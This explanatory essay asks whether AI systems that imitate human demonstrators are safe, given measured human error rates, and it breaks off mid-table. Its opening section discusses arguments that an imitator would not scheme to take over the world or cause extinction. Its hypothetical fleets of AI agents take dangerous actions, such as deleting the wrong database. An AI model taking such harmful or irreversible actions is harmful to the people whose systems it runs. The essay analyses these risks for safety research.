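# Human error rates and the safety of AI systems that imitate people

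## How imitating humans is supposed to keep an AI system safe

In imitation learning, engineers record what people do in many situations and train a model to act the same way. Several proposals for safe AI build on this method. The reasoning is that people seldom do catastrophic things, so a system that acts as people do, or stays statistically close to what they do, should seldom do them either. But people do make mistakes, and reliability engineers have measured how often. An accurate copy of a person makes those mistakes too, and a machine can act far more often than any person. The safety of an imitating system depends on how often people make harmful errors, and on how that rate changes when a model copies people and is then optimised further.

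### The wrong database

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to look after its servers. It trains a model on years of logs, in which each entry records what a human system administrator could see and the command they typed next. It then lets the model type commands itself. Nearly all the logged commands were sensible, but a few administrators once deleted the wrong database.

In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the wrong database server. GitLab ran its site on a primary server and kept a secondary as a standby copy. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the secondary fell behind that evening, and engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything across from the primary. One of them emptied the directory, but the copying tool hung without any useful message. At about 23:30 an engineer decided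 to empty it again but ran the deletion on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 GB was already gone. The standby was empty, the daily backups had been failing silently, and the site stayed down for about 18 hours. GitLab restored it from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours before the deletion, for load testing. The only other usable snapshot was almost a day old.

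The deletion was right on one machine but disastrous on the other. The hostnames differed by a single digit, so the two commands would look nearly identical in a log file.

### Policies, demonstrators and imitators

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) treats the whole history of actions and observations so far as the situation, since what an administrator types now may depend on something that happened an hour ago. The demonstrator is the person or group whose actions the system learns from. The imitator is a model trained to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator.

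Probabilities can describe how people act even if, like the GitLab engineer, they don't choose at random. Administrators who face much the same screen on many nights will not always type the same thing, and over enough nights their choices have frequencies. The administrators need not know what these are. In a toy example from the same paper, the demonstrator is a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices, so the imitator has to infer them from her record.

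The simplest method for doing so is behavioural cloning, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe as the most widely used approach to learning from a fixed set of recordings. It turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning: the model receives a situation and has to predict the action that the demonstrator took next. *LM-GRASP* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which for a log of *M* entries amounts to

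$$\text{average penalty} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(s,a)} \ln\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The sum runs over all logged pairs of situation *s* and action *a*, and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns to *a* in *s*. Each pair adds a penalty, which is large if the model assigned a low probability to the action the person took. Training adjusts θ to make the average penalty small.

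Suppose the logs contain 1,000 occasions on which an administrator had to empty the standby database, and on one of them the administrator emptied the primary instead. Suppose also that nothing in the log distinguishes that occasion from the rest. If the model gives the wrong deletion a probability *x*, its average penalty under this objective is −0.001 ln *x* − 0.999 ln(1 − *x*). This is smallest at *x* = 0.001, the administrators' own error rate. Setting *x* to zero would make the penalty infinite, because the logs contain one wrong deletion.

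The formula does not measure whether an action was a good idea. Foster and his co-authors state that their "expert" can be any policy and need not be optimal. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) says that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, but adds that human demonstrators are often inconsistent or too slow, so even a perfect imitation of them can perform badly.

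The trained imitator assigns a probability to every action in every situation. When another system selects from these probabilities, or has to stay close to them, they are called its base distribution. The term also applies when the probabilities are the humans' own rather than a model's estimate.

### The argument

In its informal version the argument has nothing to do with error rates. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses a "copycat" AI in Arbital's *Against mimicry*: it predicts what its user would do and then does that. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not hatch an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. (Christiano ends up thinking the approach seriously flawed, because real machines cannot copy people exactly and it is unclear what the best inexact copy would be.)

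Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a similar argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then let everyone die. An AI system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

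Both versions concern things that nobody has ever done. Deleting the wrong database is in another category, because people have done it, and an administrator who reads "never does anything you wouldn't do" might reasonably wince. For harms of this kind "never" has to become "seldom", and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda pursue a guarantee of that form: if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability with the imitator acting should have a ceiling too. In numbers, the argument goes like this:

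1. Demonstrators take dangerous actions with a small probability *p*. A dangerous action is one that causes serious harm unless someone or something corrects it in time.
2. The imitator reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, so it also takes dangerous actions with probability *p*.
3. Any later optimisation raises the probability of an action by at most a factor *A*, the amplification factor.
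4. So over *N* actions, the expected number of dangerous ones is at most *N* × *A* × *p*.

The probability *p* is the chance that a single action is dangerous, averaged over all the situations in which the demonstrators work. A mistyped command that the computer rejects is an error but adds nothing to *p*. To use invented figures, if one command in a thousand is a deletion like GitLab's, and one in a thousand of those deletions hits the wrong server, these deletions alone contribute one in a million to *p*. The second and third premises also have to hold in any situation that the AI system's earlier actions bring about, including some that the demonstrators rarely met.

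The fourth step is arithmetic. Expected numbers can be added whether or not the individual actions are independent, so the bound follows if the premises are true. The size of the bound depends on *p*, *A* and *N*.

### What repetition does to a small probability

With independent actions there is also a simple formula for the chance that at least one of them is dangerous. One action goes safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* of them all go safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one dangerous action is

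$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With *p* at one in a million and no amplification (*A* = 1), the numbers run as follows.

| Number of actions, *N* | Expected dangerous actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

An administrator who types 200 commands a day, 250 days a year, types 50,000 a year. If one in a million is dangerous, that is one dangerous command every 20 years, which most employers would be happy with. If a fleet of AI agents copied this administrator perfectly and took a billion actions a day, then each day it would do 20,000 years of the administrator's work and take about 1,000 dangerous actions. To reduce that to one a year at the same volume, *p*, the probability that an action is dangerous, would have to be about three in a trillion.

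A defender of imitation can correctly reply that five million human administrators doing the same amount of work would also produce about 1,000 dangerous commands a day. The defender's claim is that the system is as safe per action as the people it copies. Whether the total is acceptable depends on how much more work gets done once machines do it and on how many of the dangerous actions someone catches in time.

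The independence assumption is doubtful for copies of a single model, since a confusing screen that causes one copy to make an error may cause thousands to make it at once. The expected number of errors stays the same, but there are more days with no errors and some days that are much worse than average.

### Three ways to use an imitated distribution

The factor *A* depends on what the designers do with the imitator once they have it.

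In pure imitation, the agent draws each command from the imitator's probabilities and executes it. If the imitation is exact, *A* is 1 and the agent is exactly as good at the job as the administrators were.

Designers who want better performance can add a score, for example how quickly a command restores service, and have the system select high-scoring actions from those the imitator might take. One such design is the quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed it in work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so *A* cannot exceed 1/*q*. If *q* is 1%, *A* is at most 100, and the fleet's 1,000 dangerous actions a day could rise to at most 100,000.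 They would reach that number only if the dangerous actions all scored well.

The other option is reinforcement learning, in which the system starts as a copy of the imitator and then changes through trial and error to earn more reward. To keep it close to the imitator, designers subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with its distance from the imitator. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is named after the principle behind this penalty. The paper distinguishes the trusted policy, for instance that of the humans, from the base policy, which is a model that predicts them. The humans need only be reliable at avoiding the particular bad outcomes at issue. The paper describes all cutting-edge language models at the time as reinforcement learners kept near a purely predictive base policy in this way.

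The leading models of 2026 still start from human text. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public internet material, other datasets and synthetic data. But the leading models are not pure imitators, because developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's April 2026 system card indicates. Developers increasingly look for capability gains at this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

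### KL divergence

The usual measure of distance for the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

To calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *Q*, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under *P* than under *Q*, then average these logarithms over the outcomes that *P* produces. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2.

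Suppose the base distribution is a fair coin and the new system is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence of the new coin from the fair one is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors describe this divergence in terms of evidence. Someone watching the biased coin without knowing which coin it is gains an average of 0.37 nats of evidence per flip that it is the biased one. Ten flips give about 3.7 nats, which corresponds to odds of roughly 40 to 1.

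The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With *P* as the fair coin and *Q* as the biased one, the same formula gives 0.51 nats. Behavioural cloning and the penalty use opposite orders. Minimising the cloning objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, a standard result that *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (2025) cites. Cloning therefore averages over what the demonstrator does, while the penalty averages over what the new system does.

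The ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) in the formula is the amplification factor for a single outcome, relative to the base distribution. If no ratio exceeds *A*, the divergence cannot exceed ln *A*. The reverse does not hold, because the divergence is an average of logarithms and individual ratios can still be large when that average is limited. Under a KL budget, the largest divergence that the designers allow, the maximum value of *A* for a dangerous action therefore depends on how rare that action was under the base distribution.

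## How often people make errors

The argument for imitation starts from *p*, the chance that a single action by a demonstrator is dangerous. Nobody has measured *p* for people in general, but reliability engineers have spent some seventy years estimating how often people get a task wrong at all. Accidents like GitLab's begin with an error, so the error rate puts a ceiling on what such accidents can contribute to *p*. (Deliberate harm is a separate matter.)

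The human error probability is the number of errors people make on a task divided by the number of opportunities they had to make them. The number of opportunities is generally the number of times people carried out the task (He and Söffker, 2023, *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model*). An operator who turns the wrong switch twice in 1,000 attempts has a human error probability of 0.002 on that task.

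Human reliability analysis is the discipline that estimates these probabilities. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it to a 1950s study of errors in aircraft weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Kelly and Boring, 2009). The discipline later developed mostly in nuclear power, and analysts can now choose among more than fifty methods.

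### From a task to a probability

Analysts seldom have an error count for the exact task they are studying, so they have to estimate the error rate. They list the steps of the task and what could go wrong at each one, then give each possible error a nominal value, which is its probability under ordinary conditions. They raise or lower this value for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, time pressure or training that make errors more or less likely. Finally, they allow for recovery, because a colleague, an alarm or an automatic safety system may catch the error before it does harm.

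In one of Kelly and Boring's examples, operators have to isolate a reactor's cooling circuit from the system that removes its leftover heat. They fail if they don't restore power to a signal (probability 0.01), don't restore power to the control circuits (0.01), or leave two valves open. They miss the first valve with probability 0.01 but the second with probability 0.5, presumably because someone who has missed one valve is quite likely to miss the other. Both valves therefore stay open with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the probabilities of the three failures add up to 0.025.

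The rate of uncorrected errors is the overall error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors that go uncorrected. For example, if a hypothetical operator errs once in 100 attempts and a checker misses one error in ten, one attempt in 1,000 ends in an uncorrected error. The error rate before correction matters more for an AI system that imitates people, because a log of commands contains both the wrong command and the one that undid it. Published figures do not always separate the two rates.

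### Where the numbers come from

The NRC's newest collection of human error data is IDHEAS-DATA. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, sorts its sources into five groups: nuclear plant records and simulator sessions, operating records from other industries, laboratory experiments, expert judgement, and indirect evidence such as rankings of accident causes. They write that an ideal dataset would count errors and opportunities for error in the same setting, measure them repeatedly, and cover many kinds of people, tasks and conditions, but that no such data exist.

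Preischl and Hellmich took errors from German nuclear plants' reports of notifiable events and worked out how often staff had performed the same tasks. Xing and colleagues list several of the counts. Operators selected the wrong control on a panel of similar ones 7 times in 8,058 operations, or about once in 1,150. They skipped a step in a frequently performed sequence 3 times in 3,067 and forgot to operate a valve by hand once in 1,470.

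These rates are based on very few errors. If errors occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for 7 in 8,058 is about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 560. For the forgotten valve, the interval is 1 in 58,000 to 1 in 260, so that estimate is very imprecise. The counts may also be too low, since staff could have corrected some errors before anyone had to report them.

People in the same plants made errors far more often on less routine jobs. The error rate was 1 in 36 for reassembling components, 1 in 33 for connecting a cable between a test facility and a control cabinet, and 1 in 7 for transporting fuel assemblies.

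Simulators let researchers see errors that would never reach an incident report, but simulator databases differ in what they count. The NRC's SACADA database records whether a crew met a training objective, which usually takes several steps of a procedure, while the Korean HuREX database records errors at individual steps. Laboratory experiments give the best control over conditions, but the subjects are usually not licensed professionals and seldom repeat a task often enough to show how frequently a rare error occurs.

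When analysts lack counts of errors, they ask experts to estimate error rates. Kelly and Boring warn that people who know a subject well may still be poor at estimating probabilities, and that one forceful expert can sway a group.

### Published values

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, has historically been the most widely used method. Alan Swain and colleagues developed it at Sandia for the NRC in the early 1980s, using expert estimates and data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is a simplified method that the NRC uses for its own risk models. The table compares some values from both methods with the lowest error rates in the IDHEAS-DATA draft, which come from tasks done under good conditions. The THERP values, which He and Söffker reproduce, are for failures to follow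 a plant's administrative rules.

| Method or database | Task | Error probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Starting a check scheduled for every shift | 0.001 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| THERP | Using written procedures in abnormal conditions | 0.005 | 0.0005–0.05 |
| THERP | Using written procedures in normal conditions | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 |
| THERP | Carrying out weekly or monthly tests and maintenance | 0.01 | 0.002–0.05 |
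| THERP | Using written test or calibration procedures | 0.05 | 0.01–0.25 |
| THERP | Using written maintenance procedures | 0.3 | 0.06–1 |
| THERP | Using a checklist properly | 0.5 | 0.1–1 |
| SPAR-H | Action, ordinary conditions | 0.001 | – |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, ordinary conditions | 0.01 | – |
| IDHEAS-DATA | Noticing a signal, or carrying out an action | – | 0.0001–0.001 |
| IDHEAS-DATA | Understanding a situation | – | 0.001–0.01 |
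| IDHEAS-DATA | Making a decision | about 0.01 | – |

According to the THERP values, people fail to use written procedures more often in normal conditions than in abnormal ones, perhaps because they consult the manual when something has gone wrong and otherwise trust their memory. They also fail to use checklists properly half the time, but someone who ticks everything off at the end may well have done every item, so this is not the rate at which items are missed.

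To get a THERP range, the analyst divides the central value by an error factor for the lower end and multiplies by it for the upper end, so 0.01 with an error factor of 5 gives 0.002 to 0.05. Kelly and Boring explain that the central value is the median of a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values. The mean is about 1.6 times the median when the error factor is 5 and about 2.7 times the median when it is 10. The expected number of errors depends on the mean, so multiplying a THERP median by a large number of actions gives too low a total. SPAR-H values don't have this problem because they are already means.

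HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique of 1986, starts from generic types of task. The analyst picks the type that most resembles the task at hand and takes its nominal value. For each adverse condition the method has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect is present. He and Söffker give the resulting factor as

$$\text{factor} = (\text{maximum multiplier} - 1) \times \text{proportion} + 1$$

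If a shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11, and the analyst judges that 40% of this effect applies, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. A nominal error probability of 0.003 then becomes 0.015. NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment), a later method for nuclear plants, also works from generic tasks. In He and Söffker's summary, its values range from 0.0001 to 0.2.

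### Skill, rules and knowledge

Much of the variation in these tables follows a distinction that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew in 1979 between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised and needs hardly any conscious control, like typing a familiar command. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a remembered rule or written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, the situation is new and no rule fits, so the person has to work out what to do.

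Researchers had long assumed that errors become more frequent in that order. He and Söffker tried to quantify this using three collections of error probabilities: THERP, NARA and a database for the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. They sorted the tasks in each collection into Rasmussen's categories and averaged the ends of the resulting ranges.

| Behaviour | THERP | Savannah River | NARA | Average |
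|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.0001–0.005 | 0.00003–0.005 | 0.0001–0.006 | 0.00007–0.0053 |
| Rule-based | 0.0001–0.05 | 0.003–0.03 | 0.001–0.02 | 0.001–0.033 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.001–1 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.006–0.2 | 0.003–0.5 |

The upper end of the error probability range rises from about 1 in 200 for skilled routine to 1 in 2 for unfamiliar problems. But the ranges overlap so much that an error probability of 0.004 would fit any of the three categories. Sorting the tasks into these categories also took judgement. The authors compared each task with eight features of the different kinds of error, then checked the result with a decision tree. When the two methods disagreed, they mostly went with the eight features.

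Agreement between the three databases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Savannah River database is partly based on THERP. SPAR-H's error probabilities are also derived from THERP. A mistake in Swain's original tables could therefore appear in several places and look like confirmation.

The GitLab deletion was a slip, the typical skill-based error. The engineer had a sensible plan but carried it out on the wrong machine. People usually notice slips quickly, as that engineer did. Errors in choosing a rule or in reasoning are harder to notice, and He and Söffker report that people often need someone or something outside the task to reveal them.

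### Error rates outside nuclear power

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's message back to show they have understood it. Prinzo and colleagues counted misread or missing items in thousands of these transmissions. The error rate was 3.6% for messages with five key items, 11% with eleven and 32% with seventeen. Above twenty items, pilots got more than half of the messages wrong.

Longer messages offer more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the increase. If the percentages are shares of messages with at least one error, and errors on the items in a message are independent, then the error rate per item is about 0.7% in the five-item messages and roughly three times as high, 2.2%, in the seventeen-item ones. The only prevalent adverse conditions Xing and colleagues found in these transmissions were complexity and the lack of a second person checking.

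Interruptions have a similar effect on a much simpler task. Altmann and colleagues trained people to carry out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer and then interrupted them. Participants lost their place 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a three-second interruption, 10% after a 13-second one and 14% after a 22-second one. Their other errors, such as carrying out the correct step wrongly, stayed at 2%.

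Error rates depend on the task and the conditions, so a single figure for "human error" would mean very little. For example, a system administrator who answers a message halfway through a procedure may be several times more likely to skip a command afterwards, and the command log will probably not show the interruption.

### What bad conditions do to the estimate

SPAR-H has the most explicit arithmetic for such conditions. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain that the nominal error rate of 0.001 for an action reflects simple tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The nominal rate of 0.01 for diagnosis covers every kind of thinking, from interpreting confusing instruments to simply deciding to act. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics,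 fitness for duty, and work processes.

Suppose an operator has to set up valves in an unfamiliar arrangement during a serious accident, and the valves have poor labels. On the worksheets in Kelly and Boring's course, extreme stress multiplies the error probability by 5, high complexity by 5 and poor ergonomics by 10. The combined multiplier is 250, and the plain product is

$$0.001 \times 5 \times 5 \times 10 = 0.25$$

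With three or more adverse factors, the worksheet requires a correction:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 250}{0.001 \times (250 - 1) + 1} = \frac{0.25}{1.249} \approx 0.20$$

This amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the probability stays below 1 however large the multiplier is. A probability of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 250 gives 250 to 999, a probability of 250/1,249, or 0.20.

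The correction makes little difference for the action alone, but the diagnosis needs it, because the same three factors would give 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, which is not a probability. The corrected value is about 0.72. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out. With both included, the chance that the operator fails in at least one is about 0.77, nearly four times the corrected figure for the action alone. Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the uncorrected product exceeds 1, so under their rule the action's probability would stay at 0.25.

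A more serious doubt is whether the factors should be multiplied at all. Patten and colleagues measured drivers' errors while varying experience and task complexity. Experienced drivers on a simple task had an error rate of 0.12. Low experience alone raised it to 0.21, and high complexity alone raised it to 0.25. Inexperienced drivers on a complex task had an error rate of 0.32, which is close to the 0.34 predicted by adding the two increases and well below the roughly 0.44 predicted by multiplying the two effects (0.12 × 1.75 × 2.08).

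The driving result is typical. NRC staff identified more than two hundred papers in which researchers had varied two or more factors both separately and together. Xing and colleagues report that in most of the data they reviewed, adding the separate effects predicted the combined effect well, while multiplying them tended to overestimate it. Liu and Liu reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis of 31 papers.

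There are exceptions in which two factors together cause more errors than their separate effects would suggest. Pilots reading brightly lit dials in a centrifuge made 7% errors at both twice and four times normal gravity. When the dials were very dim, the error rate was 20% at the lower acceleration and 45% at the higher one. Because the higher acceleration made no difference in bright light, adding or multiplying the separate effects would have predicted only 20%. Xing and colleagues also describe people whose working memory is nearly filled by one task. When they take on a second task that also needs memory, their error rate exceeds the sum of the rates for the two tasks done separately.

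Adding the three multipliers in the valve example instead of multiplying them gives an error probability for the action of about 0.02, a tenth of the SPAR-H figure. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, models a human action through five functions (detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams). A separate NRC project has examined the technical basis for adding the effects of the factors behind such multipliers.

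### The lowest values analysts will accept

Kelly and Boring put exceptionally good performance between 1 error in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, average performance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and poor performance between 1 in 10 and certain failure. They add that regulation creates a temptation to push estimates lower, which they call unrealistic.

Analysts set minimums for their estimates of human error rates, called human performance limiting values, and don't go below them however favourable the conditions. Without a minimum, SPAR-H could produce implausibly low estimates. For an action with plenty of time, a highly trained operator, good ergonomics and good work processes, it gives an error rate of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one error in 800,000.

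Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for a single error probability. They give the example of heart attacks, which kill men aged 40 to 50 at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An analyst can ignore that risk when estimating an error probability of 1 in 1,000, but an estimate of one in a million cannot be right if the operator is about as likely to die of a heart attack while working. Many other far-fetched failures also start to matter at that level.

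The argument compares a rate per hour with a probability per task, which is a little loose because many tasks take seconds. It also concerns people who fail to do something, so the minimum rate it gives need not apply to each particular wrong action. An administrator who collapses at the keyboard will not restore the database, but probably won't delete another one either. The far-fetched failures do include wrong actions, though, and the German counts, with at most a few thousand opportunities each, are much too small to show whether any particular wrong action is rarer than 1 in 100,000.

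Whaley and colleagues concede that some highly repetitive, highly skilled work, such as taking weapons apart, may have lower error rates. They are more doubtful that unlimited time has the same effect. Operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, had many hours available and still made mistakes.

The fleet of AI agents imagined earlier needed a *p* of about three in a trillion to keep dangerous actions down to one a year. That is more than three million times lower than the floor, the lowest error rate analysts normally accept. Even if the people the agents copied made errors only at the floor rate, at most about one error in three million could be dangerous.

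### Checking the predictions

Kelly and Boring write that THERP "validates as well or better than any other technique", but the general standard among these techniques is not high. Xing and colleagues write that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that their uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, still lists a lack of validated models and data among the field's main difficulties. The NRC released the final IDHEAS-DATA report in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* in July 2025.

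Xing and colleagues compared expert estimates of how much poor training increases errors with operating records and experiments. Experts judged that poor training makes people about ten times more likely to miss a signal, but the measured increase was two to four times. For errors in carrying out actions, experts again estimated about ten times, while the data showed two to five. The gap was widest for decisions, where experts estimated a factor of 20 and the measured factor was two or three.

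Overestimating how much poor training raises error rates is cautious when predicting errors by badly trained staff, but it exaggerates the benefit of better training. In 2018 an NRC panel judged that including certain emergency equipment in plants' systematic training programmes would cut errors tenfold. Effects measured elsewhere suggest a smaller reduction.

Simulators allow a more direct test, in which analysts predict how often crews will fail and real crews then attempt the task. Researchers ran a benchmark like this at Halden in Norway between 2006 and 2010, and a later US study used four crews from an American plant in three scenarios. In one US scenario, the crews lost two cooling supplies at once, a rare combination their training had not covered. They had to stop the reactor coolant pumps and start another pump. All four stopped the coolant pumps between 7.6 and 11.5 minutes into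 the scenario, but Xing and colleagues list no time at which any crew started the other pump.

If, as it appears, all four crews failed, the result is informative despite the small sample. Assuming that crews fail independently, four failures out of four would have a chance of 1 in 10,000 under a predicted failure probability of 0.1, but about 35% under a prediction of 0.77, the figure from the valve example. Small probabilities are far harder to test this way. With a true error probability of 0.001, researchers would have to run the scenario about a thousand times to expect a single failure, and no plant can spare its crews for that. Simulators can therefore do least to confirm the low values in the tables, which cover most everyday work.

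Two analysts can also predict different error rates for the same task. For the operator with the badly labelled valves, one analyst might count only the action, rate stress as high (×2) and complexity as moderate (×2), and assume that the operator's training makes up for the labels, which gives an error probability of 0.004. An analyst who makes the harsher choices and includes diagnosis gets 0.77, nearly 200 times as much. Few real disagreements will be this extreme, but the method leaves all these choices to the analyst's judgement. Whaley and colleagues warn in particular against counting one difficulty twice, for example by marking a task down for complexity and again for the extra time that the complexity requires.

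The estimated error rate also depends on how finely an analyst divides a task. THERP requires analysts to divide it into subtasks, and Kelly and Boring complain that people often misapply the method by skipping this step. SPAR-H does not require it. If an error in any of twenty steps can ruin a task, and each step has an error probability of 0.001, the task fails about 2% of the time. An analyst who treats the whole task as one SPAR-H action under ordinary conditions gets an estimate of 0.1%.

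Where several things must all go wrong, a finer division lowers the estimate, sometimes absurdly far. Three people who each miss an error once in 100 times will all miss it once in a million times if their failures are independent, but they seldom are. In the cooling-circuit example, treating the two valves as independent would change the chance of leaving both open from 0.005 to 0.0001, a fiftyfold reduction even though nothing had been made safer. NRC guidance therefore also recommends a lower bound of 1 in 100,000 for combinations of human failures. According to Whaley and colleagues, this bound was mainly meant to make analysts stop and ask whether the failures were really independent, and analysts who could show that they were could use a lower figure.

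## When an error becomes an accident

For a simple action, reliability engineers expect about one error in 1,000 attempts. Alyssa Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), estimates that American drivers make only one fatal decision in ten billion. The figures are compatible because the engineers count all errors, while Vance counts only the fatal ones. Most errors kill nobody, partly because people correct them and work in surroundings where a mistake often does no harm. A machine that copies people may not have these safeguards.

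### One fatal decision in ten billion

Vance wanted to explain why self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of deep learning. She starts from about one death per 100 million miles on US roads and supposes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 100 = 10{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ decisions per death}$$

For airlines, she starts with 40 million flights a year, a handful of fatal crashes and 100 chances per flight for the pilot to crash the plane, which gives about one fatal crash per billion chances. For cosmetic surgery on healthy patients, she starts with one death in 300,000 operations and 200 chances per operation to kill the patient, which gives one death per 60 million chances. She presents all of these as rough estimates.

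Newer data hardly change the road figure. Crashes killed an estimated 16,750 people in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. At 100 decisions per mile, that is one death in 9.8 billion decisions. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for all of 2025, or one in 9.1 billion decisions.

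The airline figure is somewhat worse than hers. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, and an average of one per 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025. With 100 chances per flight, the five-year rate is one fatal accident per 560 million chances.

The weak point is Vance's figure of 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. In the comments under her post, ArthurB objected that drivers make many more decisions than that, but most aren't life-or-death because drivers can usually correct a bad decision with another one. Ivan Vendrov made a related point about her comparison with image classifiers, which misread about one handwritten digit in 1,000. He said she was comparing simple errors with road deaths, which are catastrophes that nobody managed to avoid. For example, a driver who sees something puzzling ahead can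 slow down without working out what it is.

### The choice of denominator

Nobody has measured how many decisions a driver makes per mile, and the number depends on what counts as a decision. The table expresses the same road death rate, 1.02 per 100 million miles, in several units.

| Unit | Assumed frequency | Units per death |
|---|---|---|
| Year of driving | 14,500 miles per year | 6,700 |
| Life-or-death decision | one per 10 miles (invented) | 9.8 million |
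| Mile | – | 98 million |
| Driving error | one per 0.4 miles | 245 million |
| Decision, as Vance counts them | 100 per mile | 9.8 billion |
| Steering adjustment | ten per second at 30 mph (invented) | 118 billion |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 17 million, although they describe the same drivers and the same deaths. The yearly mileage comes from a traffic safety textbook published by Science Serving Society. The error rate comes from the American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965), which counted 143,695 errors, about 13 per driver. The count is old, and a stricter or more lenient observer would have recorded a different total.

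AI agents make the problem worse. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A command takes several tokens, and a task may take many commands. Suppose that one task in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, and that each task takes 50 commands of 40 tokens each. The accident rate is then one per 1,000 tasks, one per 50,000 commands or one per two million tokens. A developer could make the agent look safer by quoting the rate per token.

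None of these units has an agreed human equivalent. Keystrokes are perhaps closest to tokens, but reliability engineers don't publish error rates per keystroke, and a typist can delete a wrong letter before pressing Enter. Human error probabilities usually refer to a task or a step in a procedure, and an agent may divide the same work differently.

The expected number of dangerous actions, *N* × *A* × *p*, doesn't depend on the unit as long as *N* and *p* use the same one. In the example above, where a task takes 2,000 tokens, combining *p* from a table of errors per task with *N* from a count of tokens would overstate the number by a factor of 2,000. The command is probably the best unit for an agent that looks after servers, since nothing outside the agent changes until a command runs.

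### From slip to accident

An event tree is a diagram that engineers use to follow an error through the points at which something could stop it. Each branch has a probability, and the analyst multiplies along the path that ends in an accident. With three branches, the calculation is

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{slip}) \times P(\text{person misses it}) \times P(\text{surroundings do not absorb it})$$

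The second probability applies only to cases where a slip has happened, and the third only to slips that the person has missed. The following example uses invented numbers to show how an ordinary error rate can produce Vance's figure. The slip is a car drifting towards the edge of its lane.

| Branch | Assumed probability | Cases left out of 10 billion decisions |
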